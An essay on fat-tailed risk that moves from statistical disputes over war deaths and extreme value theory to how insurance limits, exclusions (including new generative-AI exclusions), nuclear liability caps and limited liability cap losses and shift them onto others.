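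A simulation by Taleb has the same weakness. In *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, he started from the Second World War's death toll, added random wars drawn from his fitted distribution, and drew the best straight line through the result. He repeated this 100,000 times, and the slopes varied so much that the apparent fall in deaths since 1945 was well within the noise. But the test could not have detected even a complete end to war. On his figures, if every one of the roughly 206 later conflicts had killed nobody, the line would have fallen by only about 32,000 deaths per conflict, and the typical scatter was 404,000.

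The economist Michael Spagat also pointed out in a talk that "long peace" originally meant the absence of war between great powers. A study that pools every kind of conflict since Roman times can easily miss a change that affects a few dozen states.

### How long a peace has to last

Aaron Clauset helped design the power-law tests that most data sets don't convincingly pass. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) describes his test, first published in 2018, of the 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003 and killed at least 1,000 soldiers. He found that deaths in the larger wars fit a power law with a tail exponent of about 0.53, and that new wars arrive at a constant rate of about one every two years. Lewis Fry Richardson, a meteorologist, had proposed both patterns in the 1940s.

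Clauset called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths. From 1823 to 1939, a large war began every 6.2 years on average. From 1940 to 2003, five began, or one every 12.8 years. To test whether chance could explain the difference, he kept each war's starting date but gave it a death toll drawn at random from the whole record. About 62 percent of the simulated histories contained a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars. He calculated that the recent pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years before chance became an implausible explanation.

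The 62 percent is the chance that such a quiet stretch would turn up anywhere in 181 years, but Pinker's claim is about one period that began after one event. The same data contain 38 wars since 1946. If each had a one in four chance of being large, five or fewer would be large about 6 percent of the time. That is suggestive but not decisive evidence for Pinker's claim, and it somewhat overstates his case because people noticed the period for being peaceful. Clauset says his results rule out a dramatic change but not a smaller one. He told Nautilus that a model with information on who fought, where and why might need fewer than 100 years to detect a change.

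The dispute is also about how to measure war deaths. Pinker uses deaths per head of the world's population, which falls almost automatically as the population grows. Clauset uses the unadjusted number of deaths because he sees little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. Both choices affect the conclusion, and a reader who cares about an individual's risk of dying in a war has good reason to prefer Pinker's.

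Later research has not settled the matter. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller used the same database and found that any decline in the deadliness of war was within normal variation, though states began fewer conflicts after the Cold War, according to Ohio State University's Mershon Center. The statistician Nils Lid Hjort and his colleagues modelled the full range of war sizes instead of counting only the large wars, and found signs of a shift towards smaller wars at some point in the two decades after 1945. By contrast, *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* found that the gaps between interstate conflicts also follow a power law, so very long gaps would be less surprising than under a constant rate.

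In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) used yearly estimates of battle deaths in conflicts between 1946 and 2008 to measure how much the killing rose or fell from one year to the next. A tenfold rise was about as likely as a tenfold fall, and large wars became large mainly because the fighting intensified. Civil wars tended to calm down once they were very deadly. Wars between states showed no such tendency, though there were only 18 of them to study. So even after a war has begun, its final size remains extremely uncertain.

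None of these data sets covers Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. This war of conquest by a great power weakens Pinker's point about territory, though great powers have still not fought each other directly. The death tolls are consistent with either no change or a substantial decline. Pinker's best evidence is how states recruit, spend and plan, which Taleb's statistics do not address. The death tolls do support Taleb on the size of a possible war, since nothing in them suggests an upper limit below the world's population.

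### Extreme value theory

Cirillo and Taleb's study used extreme value theory, which many statisticians regard as the proper way to handle rare events. The theory's central theorem is that, for a very wide class of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. A statistician can therefore ignore the ordinary values, estimate the distribution's two parameters from the extremes and extrapolate. One parameter sets the scale, and the other, the shape parameter, is 1/α when tails are fat. Dutch engineers have used the theory to choose heights for sea dikes from little more than a century of records.

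This partly solves the inverse problem by reducing a huge choice of curves to one family. But it doesn't determine how high the threshold must be for the approximation to be good, and the fitted numbers remain as uncertain as before. In 2009 Taleb dismissed the theory because its results still depended on an exponent that nobody could measure well. He also wrote that it worked better on computers than in reality and had failed completely in the financial crisis.

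By 2015 Taleb was using it himself, and in his 2020 book he named it as one of the few branches of risk research where people reason correctly about extremes. In *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field by many contributors, Cirillo recommended it for "prudential forecasts" of war, with many caveats.

Taleb's purpose was mostly what changed. In 2009 he was attacking banks that used models to calculate exactly how much they could lose and then borrowed up to that limit. In the war study, he and Cirillo used the theory to show that a recorded average was too low, which is a reason for caution rather than for taking more risk. They also had a known maximum, the world's population, whereas a bank's losses on some contracts have no such limit. And they relied on the shape parameter only because it is far more stable than the sample average.

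His old objection still applies. The shape parameter in the war study has a standard error of about 0.13, and changing the parameter by that amount changes the shadow mean by roughly a third under the paper's formula. The estimate is precise enough to show that the recorded average is misleading, but not to price an insurance policy. Extreme value theory seems most useful for setting a cautious minimum, such as the lowest acceptable height for a dike, and least useful for deciding how much risk someone can safely add.

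### Dragon kings

Didier Sornette, a physicist who founded the Financial Crisis Observatory at ETH Zurich, accepts that markets have fat tails but disputes that all extremes are unforeseeable. In 2009 he proposed the term "dragon kings" for events too large to fit the power law that describes the rest. He attributes them to special mechanisms, such as investors copying one another so that rising prices lead to further rises. These mechanisms may produce warning signs before the event.

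To detect financial bubbles, Sornette looks for a price whose growth rate keeps increasing, with swings around the trend that come faster and faster. Growth like that can't continue, and his model estimates when it is most likely to stop. It is harder to establish that a given extreme is a dragon king, since an outlier can also result from a badly fitted power law. Clauset's power law for wars fits both world wars without any special mechanism.

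Sornette's forecasts have a mixed record. In 2002 he and Wei-Xing Zhou predicted that American shares would recover briefly and then fall sharply until the first half of 2004. Shares instead rose by about a quarter in 2003. In July 2009 Sornette's group forecast that the Chinese stock market would most likely turn between July 17 and July 27. The Shanghai index peaked on August 4, only about a week after that window, and lost about a fifth of its value within weeks.

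Sornette's group later published digital fingerprints of its sealed forecasts, so that nobody could accuse it of rewriting them afterwards. Scoring the forecasts still takes judgement, because in his theory a bubble can end without a crash, and a slow decline may count as a success. A few well-known hits and misses can't show whether his warnings beat chance. That would require counting every warning, including those that nothing followed. Even a reliable warning would only indicate when a bubble is likely to end, not how far prices would then fall.

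## Changing the exposure instead of improving the forecast

People who cannot estimate the chance of a disaster can often still limit the harm it would do them. In his 2020 book, Taleb separates a variable, such as a share price, from the payoff, its effect on a particular person. In his example, unemployment in Senegal may affect the accounts of the International Monetary Fund but has little effect on somebody's grandmother. He argues that people cannot control the variable but have some control over the payoff, and sometimes a great deal.

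### The trader who expected a rise and bet on a fall

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, illustrates this with a story he first told in 2001. A manager asks a trader whether the market is going up or down, and the trader confidently answers "up". The manager gets angry after discovering that the trader has bet on a fall. The trader sees no contradiction, because a rise would probably be small and a fall could be very large.

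In the original version, in *Fooled by Randomness*, Taleb is the trader, and he puts the chance that the market will rise slightly over the next week at about 70 percent. Suppose the rise would be 1 percent and the fall 10 percent. The average change is then 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 percent. Someone who bets on the fall will be wrong in seven weeks out of ten and still make money on average.

Most investors would accept this arithmetic. Mauboussin and Callahan (2025) of Morgan Stanley call it the Babe Ruth effect, after the baseball player who had struck out more than anyone else when he retired, yet was one of the game's greatest hitters.

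A person can also forecast correctly and still make a ruinous bet. XIV, an investment note that made money when markets were calm, collapsed in February 2018 after volatility jumped. Taleb simplifies its daily payoff to 1 − x², where x is the size of the day's price move, so a still day earns 1 and a move of 5 units loses 24. To explain fat tails, he compares two weeks that both have an average daily move of 0.71. With this payoff, the week with five one-unit moves and two still days earns 2, while the week with one five-unit move and six still days loses 18. A forecast that the average daily move would stay below 1 is correct in both weeks.

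Morgan Stanley's bet on the property market in 2007 went wrong in a similar way. Taleb likens it to buying one put option, which pays more the further a price falls below a set level, and selling two others with lower levels. If the levels are 100, 90 and 80, the position is worth 10 at a price of 85, nothing at 70 and minus 30 at 40. Such a position makes money only from a mild fall, and the bank lost about $10 billion.

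In a review of *Fooled by Randomness*, the finance professor Philippe Jorion (2001) wrote that the traders whose failures Taleb describes had all, in effect, sold options, which brought them a steady income and then a rare, spectacular loss. Jorion thought Taleb's proposed remedy, which includes buying options, was the more controversial part of the book.

The story of the trader shows that payoffs matter, but not that forecasts are unnecessary. The trader still has to estimate how far the market would fall. With a 70 percent chance of a 1 percent rise, the bet makes money only if the average fall is more than about 2.3 percent. In the 2019 version, the chance of a large fall is "very small", so the estimate matters even more. If that chance is 5 percent, the average fall has to exceed 19 percent. The trader has a better forecast than the manager, but the position isn't safe, because the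 trader has sold futures (contracts to trade at a set price on a later date), which can lose an unlimited amount if the market soars.

### Binary and open-ended payoffs

Taleb calls a payoff binary if it can take only two values, as with a lottery ticket, a bet with a friend on a football match, or a doctor's judgement of whether a patient will be alive in five years. A payoff is open-ended if its size has no clear limit, as with medical bills, war deaths, the sales of a new product, or the depth of a recession.

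The same event can be binary for one person and open-ended for another. An election result is binary for someone who has bet $20 on it, but not for a company whose taxes depend on the winner's policies. In his 2009 paper, Taleb contrasts the rating of a wine with the credit rating of a complicated security. A misleading wine rating leads to a disappointing dinner, whereas mistaken credit ratings have bankrupted banks.

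The chance of success and the expected payoff from success can even move in opposite directions. Suppose several business ventures each have log-normally distributed returns that average $1 million. If the logarithm of the return has a standard deviation of 0.2, the venture has a 46 percent chance of beating its average, and the returns that do so average about $1.2 million. If the standard deviation is 4, the chance is only 2.3 percent, but those returns average about $43 million. A forecaster should predict that the riskier venture won't beat its average, but an investor who can afford many such ventures may still want it.

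A binary contract, which pays a fixed sum if an event happens, protects people badly against an open-ended loss because nobody can know beforehand how large the sum should be. Taleb compares a contract that pays out if there is an economic "collapse" to health insurance that pays the same amount to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness. This problem is also one of his objections to prediction markets, where people bet on whether events will happen.

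### The four quadrants

Taleb's 2009 paper sorts decisions by whether the quantity is thin-tailed or fat-tailed and whether the payoff is binary or depends on size. The table shows one decision in each of his four quadrants.

| | Binary payoff | Payoff depends on size |
|---|---|---|
| Thin-tailed quantity | First quadrant: a bet on red at roulette | Second quadrant: how much weight an airline should allow for 200 passengers |
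| Fat-tailed quantity | Third quadrant: a $100 bet with a friend that a war will begin this year | Fourth quadrant: selling unlimited insurance against hurricane damage |

Taleb regards the first three quadrants as safe for forecasting. A $100 bet on whether a war will happen is safe because the loser pays the same amount whether the war kills ten thousand people or ten million. In the fourth quadrant, rare and enormous cases dominate the result. He advises people to use the best model they can find in the first three quadrants and to trust no model in the fourth. The danger in the fourth quadrant comes only from losses. A biotechnology company is usually in that quadrant, but most of its large surprises are gains.

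In his 2008 essay for Edge, Taleb numbers the second and third quadrants the other way round from the 2009 version. The second is fat-tailed with a binary payoff, and the third is thin-tailed with a payoff that depends on size. In both versions he advises moving from the fourth quadrant to the third, but in 2009 this means making the payoff binary, while in 2008 it means "clipping tails" so that the payoff behaves as if the quantity were thin-tailed.

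The 2008 version describes most caps better. An insurance policy with a $1 million limit pays more as the damage rises, up to the limit. Its payoff is close to binary, meaning a fixed sum or nothing, only if almost every claim reaches the limit.

### What a cap does to the expected loss

The 2009 paper argues for moving in this direction on the map because people can change the payoff but not the distribution. An investor, for example, can keep most of a portfolio in very safe assets. Taleb points out that if a payoff has a floor and a ceiling, all its moments are finite, however fat the tail of the underlying quantity.

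A Pareto loss that starts at 1 shows how much this helps. The chance that the loss exceeds x is x^(−α). To find the expected loss, split it into thin layers and add up the chance that the loss reaches each one. The layers between 0 and 1 are certain, so together they contribute 1. Between 1 and a cap C, the layers contribute the integral of x^(−α), which is (1 − C^(1−α))/(α−1). The expected loss is therefore

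1 + (1 − C^(1−α))/(α−1).

With a cap of 100 and an α of 1.5, 100^(−0.5) is 0.1, so the expected loss is 1 + 0.9/0.5, or 2.8. When α is 1, the formula would divide by zero, but the integral of 1/x from 1 to 100 is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, so the expected loss is 5.6. Without a cap, the expected loss is 3 at an α of 1.5 and infinite at an α of 1.

Suppose that an insurer believes α is 1.5 when it is really 1. The table shows how much the mistake matters at different caps.

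| Cap | Expected loss if α is 1.5 | Expected loss if α is 1 | True loss as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 2 |
| 1 million | 3.0 | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| None | 3 | Infinite | Infinite |

An insurer with a cap of 100 would still lose money if it charged only 2.8 for a policy that costs 5.6 on average, but the cap would limit its losses and it would soon discover its mistake. If α is 1 and the claims are independent, the average of 1,000 capped claims will usually fall within about 0.4 of 5.6, which is far from 2.8. The insurer could then raise its prices. Without the cap, the average would never settle, so past claims would be a much worse guide to future losses.

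An insurer that caps its payouts still needs to know roughly how often losses exceed the cap, but not by how much. Taleb's formula treats the payoff as zero when the loss is below the floor or above the ceiling, but a real capped policy pays the full cap when the loss is larger. These payments account for 0.1 of the 2.8 and 1 of the 5.6.

Many practitioners rule out values of α that imply an infinite average loss, according to *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (2014), a paper on the money that banks hold against fraud, failed systems and similar losses. They argue that an infinite expected loss makes no sense for setting capital. Others reply that regulators ask for the size of a very rare loss, not the average, so the average need not exist.

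The objectors are right that no bank can lose an infinite amount. But when α is 1, the expected loss grows by about 2.3 each time the limit on losses rises tenfold, so the expected loss, though finite, still depends on where that limit lies. A low limit written into a contract solves this problem.

### Two kinds of plane crash

Taleb uses plane crashes to show when people should try to make an event rarer and when they should try to reduce the damage it does. He credits the comparison to Russ Roberts, the economist who hosts the podcast *EconTalk*. An ordinary crash kills perhaps 100 to 400 people, and no single crash can be much worse, so airlines and regulators try to make crashes rarer. If one crash could kill everyone who has ever flown, Taleb says, people should concentrate on reducing its effect.

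Taleb compares banks to the second kind of crash. He says the large American banks lost more in 1982 than they had earned in their entire history, and that the savings and loan industry did the same in 1991.

Taleb also rejects commentators' argument that Americans shouldn't worry about Ebola because it had killed only two of them, far fewer than diabetes or even accidents with bedsheets. He replies that if two billion people suddenly died, Ebola would be a much likelier cause than diabetes or bedsheets. One case of an infectious disease makes others on the same street more likely, unlike a drowning in a swimming pool. Average yearly deaths can therefore be correct and still be a poor guide to which danger could kill millions.

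The rule is good advice when α is near or below 1 but too simple when α is higher. In the Pareto example with α = 1.5, halving the frequency of losses cuts the expected loss from 3 to 1.5, while a cap of 100 cuts it only to 2.8. With α = 1, halving the frequency leaves the expected loss infinite, while the cap reduces it to 5.6. At either value, only the cap rules out a loss of a million, so it protects someone who could not survive such a loss, even when halving the frequency would save more on average.

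Sometimes people cannot do much about the size of the damage. Governments can try to stop a nuclear war from escalating, but they have more reason to trust measures that keep it from starting. Even for the second kind of crash, people may have the most control over how often it happens.

### What a cap still requires people to estimate

Taleb's advice is strongest where choosing a cap on losses does not require a forecast. A family that would go bankrupt if it lost more than $50,000 can cap its losses at that amount without knowing anything about floods. It needs to know its own finances, which are much easier to examine than the weather.

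Deciding how much to pay for the cap is harder. In the Pareto example, the expected loss above 100 is 0.01 if α is 2, 0.2 if α is 1.5 and 6.3 if α is 1.1. The fair price of protection above 100 therefore varies more than 600-fold over this range of α, and a short record may not be enough to narrow the range. The seller takes on the uncertain part of the loss and has to estimate it or charge enough to feel safe.

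Taleb argues that people can often use a bound instead of an estimate. He admires a line of Russian mathematicians, from Chebyshev to Kolmogorov, because they worked with inequalities. Someone buying insurance only needs to know that it is worth at least its price. If protection above 100 costs 0.2, even a one in ten chance that α is 1.1 makes it worth about 0.6 on average, and more to someone whom such a loss would ruin. This advantage depends on a low price. At a price of 3, the buyer has to judge whether an α of 1.1 is likely or only possible.

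*Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020) gives an example of an insurer with three policies that knows only the range, mean and mean absolute deviation (the average distance from the mean) of each policy's losses. The insurer can still calculate an upper limit on the expected amount by which total claims exceed a chosen level, even if the losses are fat-tailed and tend to occur together. It doesn't have to choose a probability distribution, but it does need reliable estimates of the mean and deviation, which take a lot of data to obtain when tails are fat.

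Caps can also fail when someone holds many capped contracts. In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015), Cirillo and Taleb point out that reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, nearly always cap their contracts but may hold many that depend on the same source of risk. A company that caps 10,000 policies at 100 each can lose 1 million if one hurricane triggers them all. Taleb had admitted in 2009 that a large enough collection of capped claims may be almost as dangerous as an uncapped one. Whoever sets the caps therefore has to judge which losses could happen together, which is also a kind of forecast.

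Many exposures involve no contract that could cap the loss. The natural limits that Cirillo and Taleb list, such as the world's population for war deaths and the size of the planet for environmental damage, are too high to protect anyone. When a harm could spread until it reached such a limit, Taleb and several colleagues argue in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) that people should avoid the exposure altogether.

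When it is unclear which row of the map a decision belongs in, Taleb's rule is to assume Extremistan, so the lower row in his 2009 paper covers quantities whose typical scale is unknown as well as those that have none. He defends this rule by arguing that people who wrongly assume fat tails pay for protection they do not need, while people who wrongly assume thin tails may be ruined.

The rule leaves very little in the upper row of the map. Taleb estimates that Gaussian quantities are at least ten times rarer than fat-tailed ones in decisions that rest on formal predictions, and he says that few decisions in Extremistan are binary. Most important decisions therefore fall in the fourth quadrant, and the map does not show which of them to deal with first. A town that cannot afford both a higher flood wall and a second hospital needs at least a rough idea of how likely a flood and an epidemic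 are, and how bad each could be, to choose between them.

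## Insurance limits, exclusions and liability caps

People have capped their losses by contract for centuries, mostly by buying insurance. An insurer agrees to pay for certain losses in return for a premium, a fixed regular payment. The deductible is the part of every loss that the buyer pays before the insurer pays anything. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. An exclusion is a cause of loss, such as flood or war, that the contract doesn't cover. Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance, which often pays the part of a large claim above an agreed amount.

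### One storm and who pays for it

Suppose a storm does $12 million of wind damage and $2 million of flood damage to a furniture factory. The owner's policy covers wind but excludes flood, and has a deductible of $100,000 and a limit of $10 million. The insurer's reinsurance pays up to $6 million of any claim once the insurer has paid the first $3 million.

| Part of the damage | Amount | Who pays |
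|---|---|---|
| Flood damage, which the policy excludes | $2 million | Owner |
| First part of the wind damage, the deductible | $0.1 million | Owner |
| Next part | $3 million | Insurer |
| Next part | $6 million | Reinsurer |
| Next part, up to the policy's limit | $1 million | Insurer |
| Wind damage above the limit | $1.9 million | Owner |

The owner loses $4 million, the insurer $4 million and the reinsurer $6 million. If the wind had done twice as much damage, the insurer and the reinsurer would have paid the same amounts, and the owner would have lost another $12 million.

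A policy limit caps the insurer's loss, but it caps the buyer's loss only if it is at least as high as the largest possible loss. A factory owner can buy a limit that high for the building, because the loss cannot exceed the cost of replacing it. This is harder with liability insurance, which pays people the policyholder has injured, because nobody knows in advance how much a court might award. A buyer who took Taleb's advice would accept a high deductible, which is a known amount, and spend the premium savings on a higher limit.

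### Exclude what you do not understand

In a 2015 talk, Taleb asked for ten lawyers for every statistician and praised insurers for using these terms to stop rare, severe losses from spiralling. Carrier Management quotes him as saying, "If I don't understand something, exclude it." He prefers taking risks he understands to taking risks first and trying to understand them later.

Taleb also told the insurers that any claim without a cap belongs to Extremistan. This blurs the distinction between a quantity and its payoff, which he is careful to make elsewhere, but the rule works for people who write contracts. An ordinary car crash can lead to a court award with no natural ceiling, so an insurer who promises to pay whatever the court decides has no limit on its possible loss.

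Taleb called earthquake and hurricane models "shockingly inaccurate", but said that insurers know this, compare several models, believe the most pessimistic one and charge more. So even insurers, his favourite industry, use forecasts to price catastrophes, and they can survive the errors because they cap payouts and price pessimistically.

Taleb's counterexample was the Names at Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of investors back insurance policies. Until the 1990s most of these investors were Names, wealthy individuals with unlimited liability for their share of any losses. In good years this was close to free income, because a Name could pledge assets to Lloyd's and still earn a return on them elsewhere. From the late 1980s, Lloyd's faced heavy claims from American workers who had breathed asbestos decades earlier, and from disasters such as the explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform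 in 1988. Some groups had also reinsured one another's largest losses, so claims they had passed on came back to them. The Names lost about £8 billion, and many were ruined.

Many of the policies had limits, but the Names had unlimited liability. Lloyd's began to admit companies with limited liability in 1994 and later stopped accepting new investors with unlimited liability. Taleb credited insurers with learning from the episode.

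### Insurers and generative AI

Insurers are now applying the same rule to generative AI, software that produces text, images and other content. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has published three exclusions for it. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, according to Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

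These claims are hard to model for two reasons. They range from 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to the $1.5 billion that the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright case. Thousands of businesses also use the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that turned into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

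The filings allow insurers to exclude AI claims but don't require them to. AIG told regulators that it had no plans to use its exclusion, and a lawyer told Jergler that nobody yet knew how broad the exclusions would be. Some of the proposed wording is very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because somebody merely alleged that AI was used. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if insurers adopted broad exclusions (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

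It makes sense for insurers to exclude risks they don't understand, since they can decline them, but the customer still has the risk and usually understands it no better. Businesses can buy separate AI policies, but according to CSIS these pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Those limits may rise, because insurers also excluded computer crime from ordinary policies and then sold separate cover for it. That market took about twenty years to mature.

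### Why some losses are hard to pool

An insurer protects itself mainly by selling many policies, so that one customer's loss has little effect on the average claim. How well this works depends on the tail of the loss distribution. With 10,000 independent policies and thin-tailed losses, the typical error in the average claim is about one hundredth of the typical deviation of a single claim. If the losses follow a power law with an α of 1.5, the error is about one twentieth of that deviation. With an α of 1.1 it is more than two fifths, so selling 10,000 policies makes the insurer little safer than selling a handful.

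Capping each claim solves much of this problem, because it makes the expected loss stable enough to estimate from past claims. But the insurer then has to decide how high a cap it can afford to offer. The table shows the expected cost of covering different layers of the power-law loss from the earlier example, which starts at 1.

| Layer of the loss | α = 2 | α = 1.5 | α = 1.1 | Highest cost as a multiple of the lowest |
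|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 1.6 | 18 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.14 | 1.3 | 144 |

A bad estimate of α does little harm to an insurer covering the bottom layer, but a reinsurer covering the top layer could charge a hundredth of the right price and not discover the mistake until a claim arrives decades later. Every layer in the table has a cap, so a cap alone doesn't make a risk easy to price.

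Alan Mills, an actuary (a specialist in calculating insurance risks), reaches a similar view in *Should Actuaries Get Another Job?* (2010), where he singles out highly leveraged reinsurance as especially sensitive to the tail. He doesn't think actuaries should give up. They can recalculate the expected loss with progressively lower values of α, as Taleb suggests and as the table does. This shows which contracts would produce the largest losses if the chosen α were wrong, though not which α is right.

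Pooling also requires losses to be independent, and the losses on the 10,000 capped policies in the earlier hurricane example were not. Suppose each of those policies has a limit of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of a full claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If a single event triggers every policy at once, the expected payment is still $100 million, but in one year out of a hundred the insurer pays $10 billion. Insurers can cap the total they will pay for any one event, which leaves their customers to bear the losses above the cap.

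AIG (American International Group) shows what can happen when nobody caps an insurer's total exposure. Before 2008 it sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower fails to repay, on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, including securities built from subprime mortgages. Many of these securities had not defaulted by September 2008, but their prices were falling and rating agencies had downgraded AIG. Both developments obliged the company to hand over cash as collateral, and it ran out. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion on September 16, 2008.

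Taleb told the insurers that AIG's trouble was "entirely a finance problem not an insurance problem". He is right that claims on houses and cars did not sink the company, though some of its insurance subsidiaries also lost heavily on mortgage securities. But AIG's credit default swaps did the same job as insurance, and each one capped what AIG could owe at the value of the debt it covered. The swaps still brought the company down because they depended on the same housing market.

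The banks that bought the swaps from AIG had done roughly what Taleb advises, but their contracts would have been worth little if AIG had failed. They collected because the government rescued AIG. Anyone who caps a loss by contract still has to judge whether the other party could pay in the circumstances that would trigger the claim.

### The nuclear accident that nobody has insured

When private insurers refuse a risk because too many losses could occur at once, governments have often agreed to cover the largest losses. Britain did so for terrorism in 1993, after IRA bombs in London, and the United States followed in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. The United States had already done the same for nuclear power in 1957 through the Price-Anderson Act, because insurers would not cover the full cost of a possible accident and electricity companies would not build reactors without a limit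 on what they might owe.

All ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so families who live near a reactor depend on this system. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. If the damage to the public is greater, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5 percent surcharge can raise this to $165.9 million. The table shows how the system would divide $40 billion of damage from one accident.

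| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurers of the site | $0.5 billion |
| Owners of all 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| The same owners, through the surcharge | $0.8 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | $23.7 billion |

The industry's liability for one accident ends at about $16.3 billion. Above that, Congress must consider what to do, but the law doesn't specify where the money would come from. The law also limits each reactor's contribution to $24.7 million a year, so collecting the owners' full contributions would take nearly seven years.

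No accident has gone beyond the first layer of insurance. The largest payout, about $71 million, followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They gave evacuees advances for living expenses and asked for any unspent money back, and people returned several thousand dollars.

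The best argument for the system is that reactor owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims don't have to spend years proving fault. In effect, victims trade an unlimited claim that might fail for a limited one that will probably succeed quickly. The Congressional Research Service also considers the limits crucial to the birth of the industry, and the industry still says that nobody would build new American reactors without them.

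Critics reply that the limit is a subsidy, since reactor owners do not pay for the worst accidents they could cause. The subsidy is worth the expected damage above $16.3 billion, which hardly anyone can estimate and for which no premium exists. Insurers do price the first $500 million of cover. The average site paid about $1.5 million for it in 2025, which would pay for one full claim per site about every 330 years.

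The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to press reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. The Service calculates that a similar American accident, with releases from three reactors at one site, would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion if each reactor counted as a separate incident. If the authorities treated them as one incident, the limit would be $16.3 billion.

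Unlimited liability protects victims only up to the assets of the company that owes it. Japanese law already made Tokyo Electric, the owner of the Fukushima plant, liable without limit, and the government still had to step in because the company could not pay. Some governments openly accept this. Argentina caps a reactor operator's liability at $80 million and provides unlimited public funds above that, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026). Taxpayers there bear the losses from an extreme accident, but victims know who will pay them.

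The effect on safety is harder to judge. An American owner whose reactor melts down pays the same shared charge as owners who did nothing wrong, which weakens the penalty. But the owner also loses the reactor, which is a powerful reason to avoid accidents of any size. The limit probably matters most for decisions that affect only how bad a disaster would be, such as whether to build near a large city, because once damage passes $16.3 billion, the owner has no financial reason to limit it further.

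### Limited liability for shareholders

Most large companies have a simpler kind of cap, which limits shareholders' losses to what they paid for their shares. If a company fails, its lenders, its suppliers and anyone it has injured divide what is left and bear the rest of the loss.

Limited liability makes it much easier to raise money from strangers. If shareholders could lose everything they owned, as the Names at Lloyd's could, they would need to know how the managers behaved and how rich the other shareholders were, because creditors would collect from whoever could pay. Spreading money across fifty companies would increase the risk of ruin, since any one of them could bankrupt the investor. Capping the loss lets people back risky ventures without watching them closely, including the biotechnology companies and other gambles with large possible gains that Taleb likes.

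The same cap can make a harmful gamble attractive. Suppose a company with $10 million of its own money considers a venture with a 90 percent chance of earning $5 million and a 10 percent chance of doing $100 million of damage to its neighbours. The venture's average result is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5 million dollars. The shareholders can lose only $10 million, so their average result is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5 million dollars. They gain because the neighbours bear the other $90 million of damage, an average loss of $9 million.

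Economists call it moral hazard when protection from a loss makes people less careful to prevent it. Deductibles are partly meant to reduce moral hazard, since a policyholder who pays the first part of every loss still has a reason to avoid one. Insurers can also require precautions before they sell a policy. American fire insurers founded the association that writes many of the country's fire codes, and car insurers pay for crash tests.

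Insurers do not always check their customers' precautions. According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied insurance against computer crime and concluded that insurers competed on price, asked few hard questions about security and routinely paid ransoms to criminals. Insurance seems to make customers more careful when the insurer can see what they are doing, as with sprinklers in a warehouse, and less careful when it can't.

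### Skin in the game

Taleb has long attacked people who keep gains and pass on losses. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013), he and the philosopher Constantine Sandis argue that anyone whose actions might harm others should face some harm too. They cite the code of Hammurabi, about 3,800 years old, under which a builder was put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. They call this the best rule of risk management ever, because the builder knows more about the house than any inspector and can hide shoddy work in the foundations.

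Taleb and his co-author argue that bankers and company managers receive bonuses in good years and never repay them after bad ones. In a simple version of their model, a manager takes a share of each year's profit until the first big loss, then leaves. The manager's expected total pay is the share, times the profit in a good year, times F/(1−F), where F is the chance of a good year, so it does not depend on the size of the loss.

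Suppose the manager takes 10 percent of each year's gains. One strategy earns $1 million in 60 percent of years and loses $1 million in the others, for an average gain of $200,000 a year. Another earns $1 million in 95 percent of years and loses $30 million in the others, for an average loss of $550,000. Before the first loss, the manager can expect to collect $150,000 from the profitable strategy and $1.9 million from the unprofitable one. Investors also tend to give more money to managers with no losses on their records, so the fund is often at its largest when the loss comes.

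The argument explains well why managers might be tempted to hide risks, but the paper's evidence that they did so is weaker. Taleb and Sandis point out that American managers received over $400 billion between 2000 and 2010, while shareholders lost up to $2 trillion compared with holding cash. These figures don't show that managers hid risks, because share prices can also fall for reasons no manager controls.

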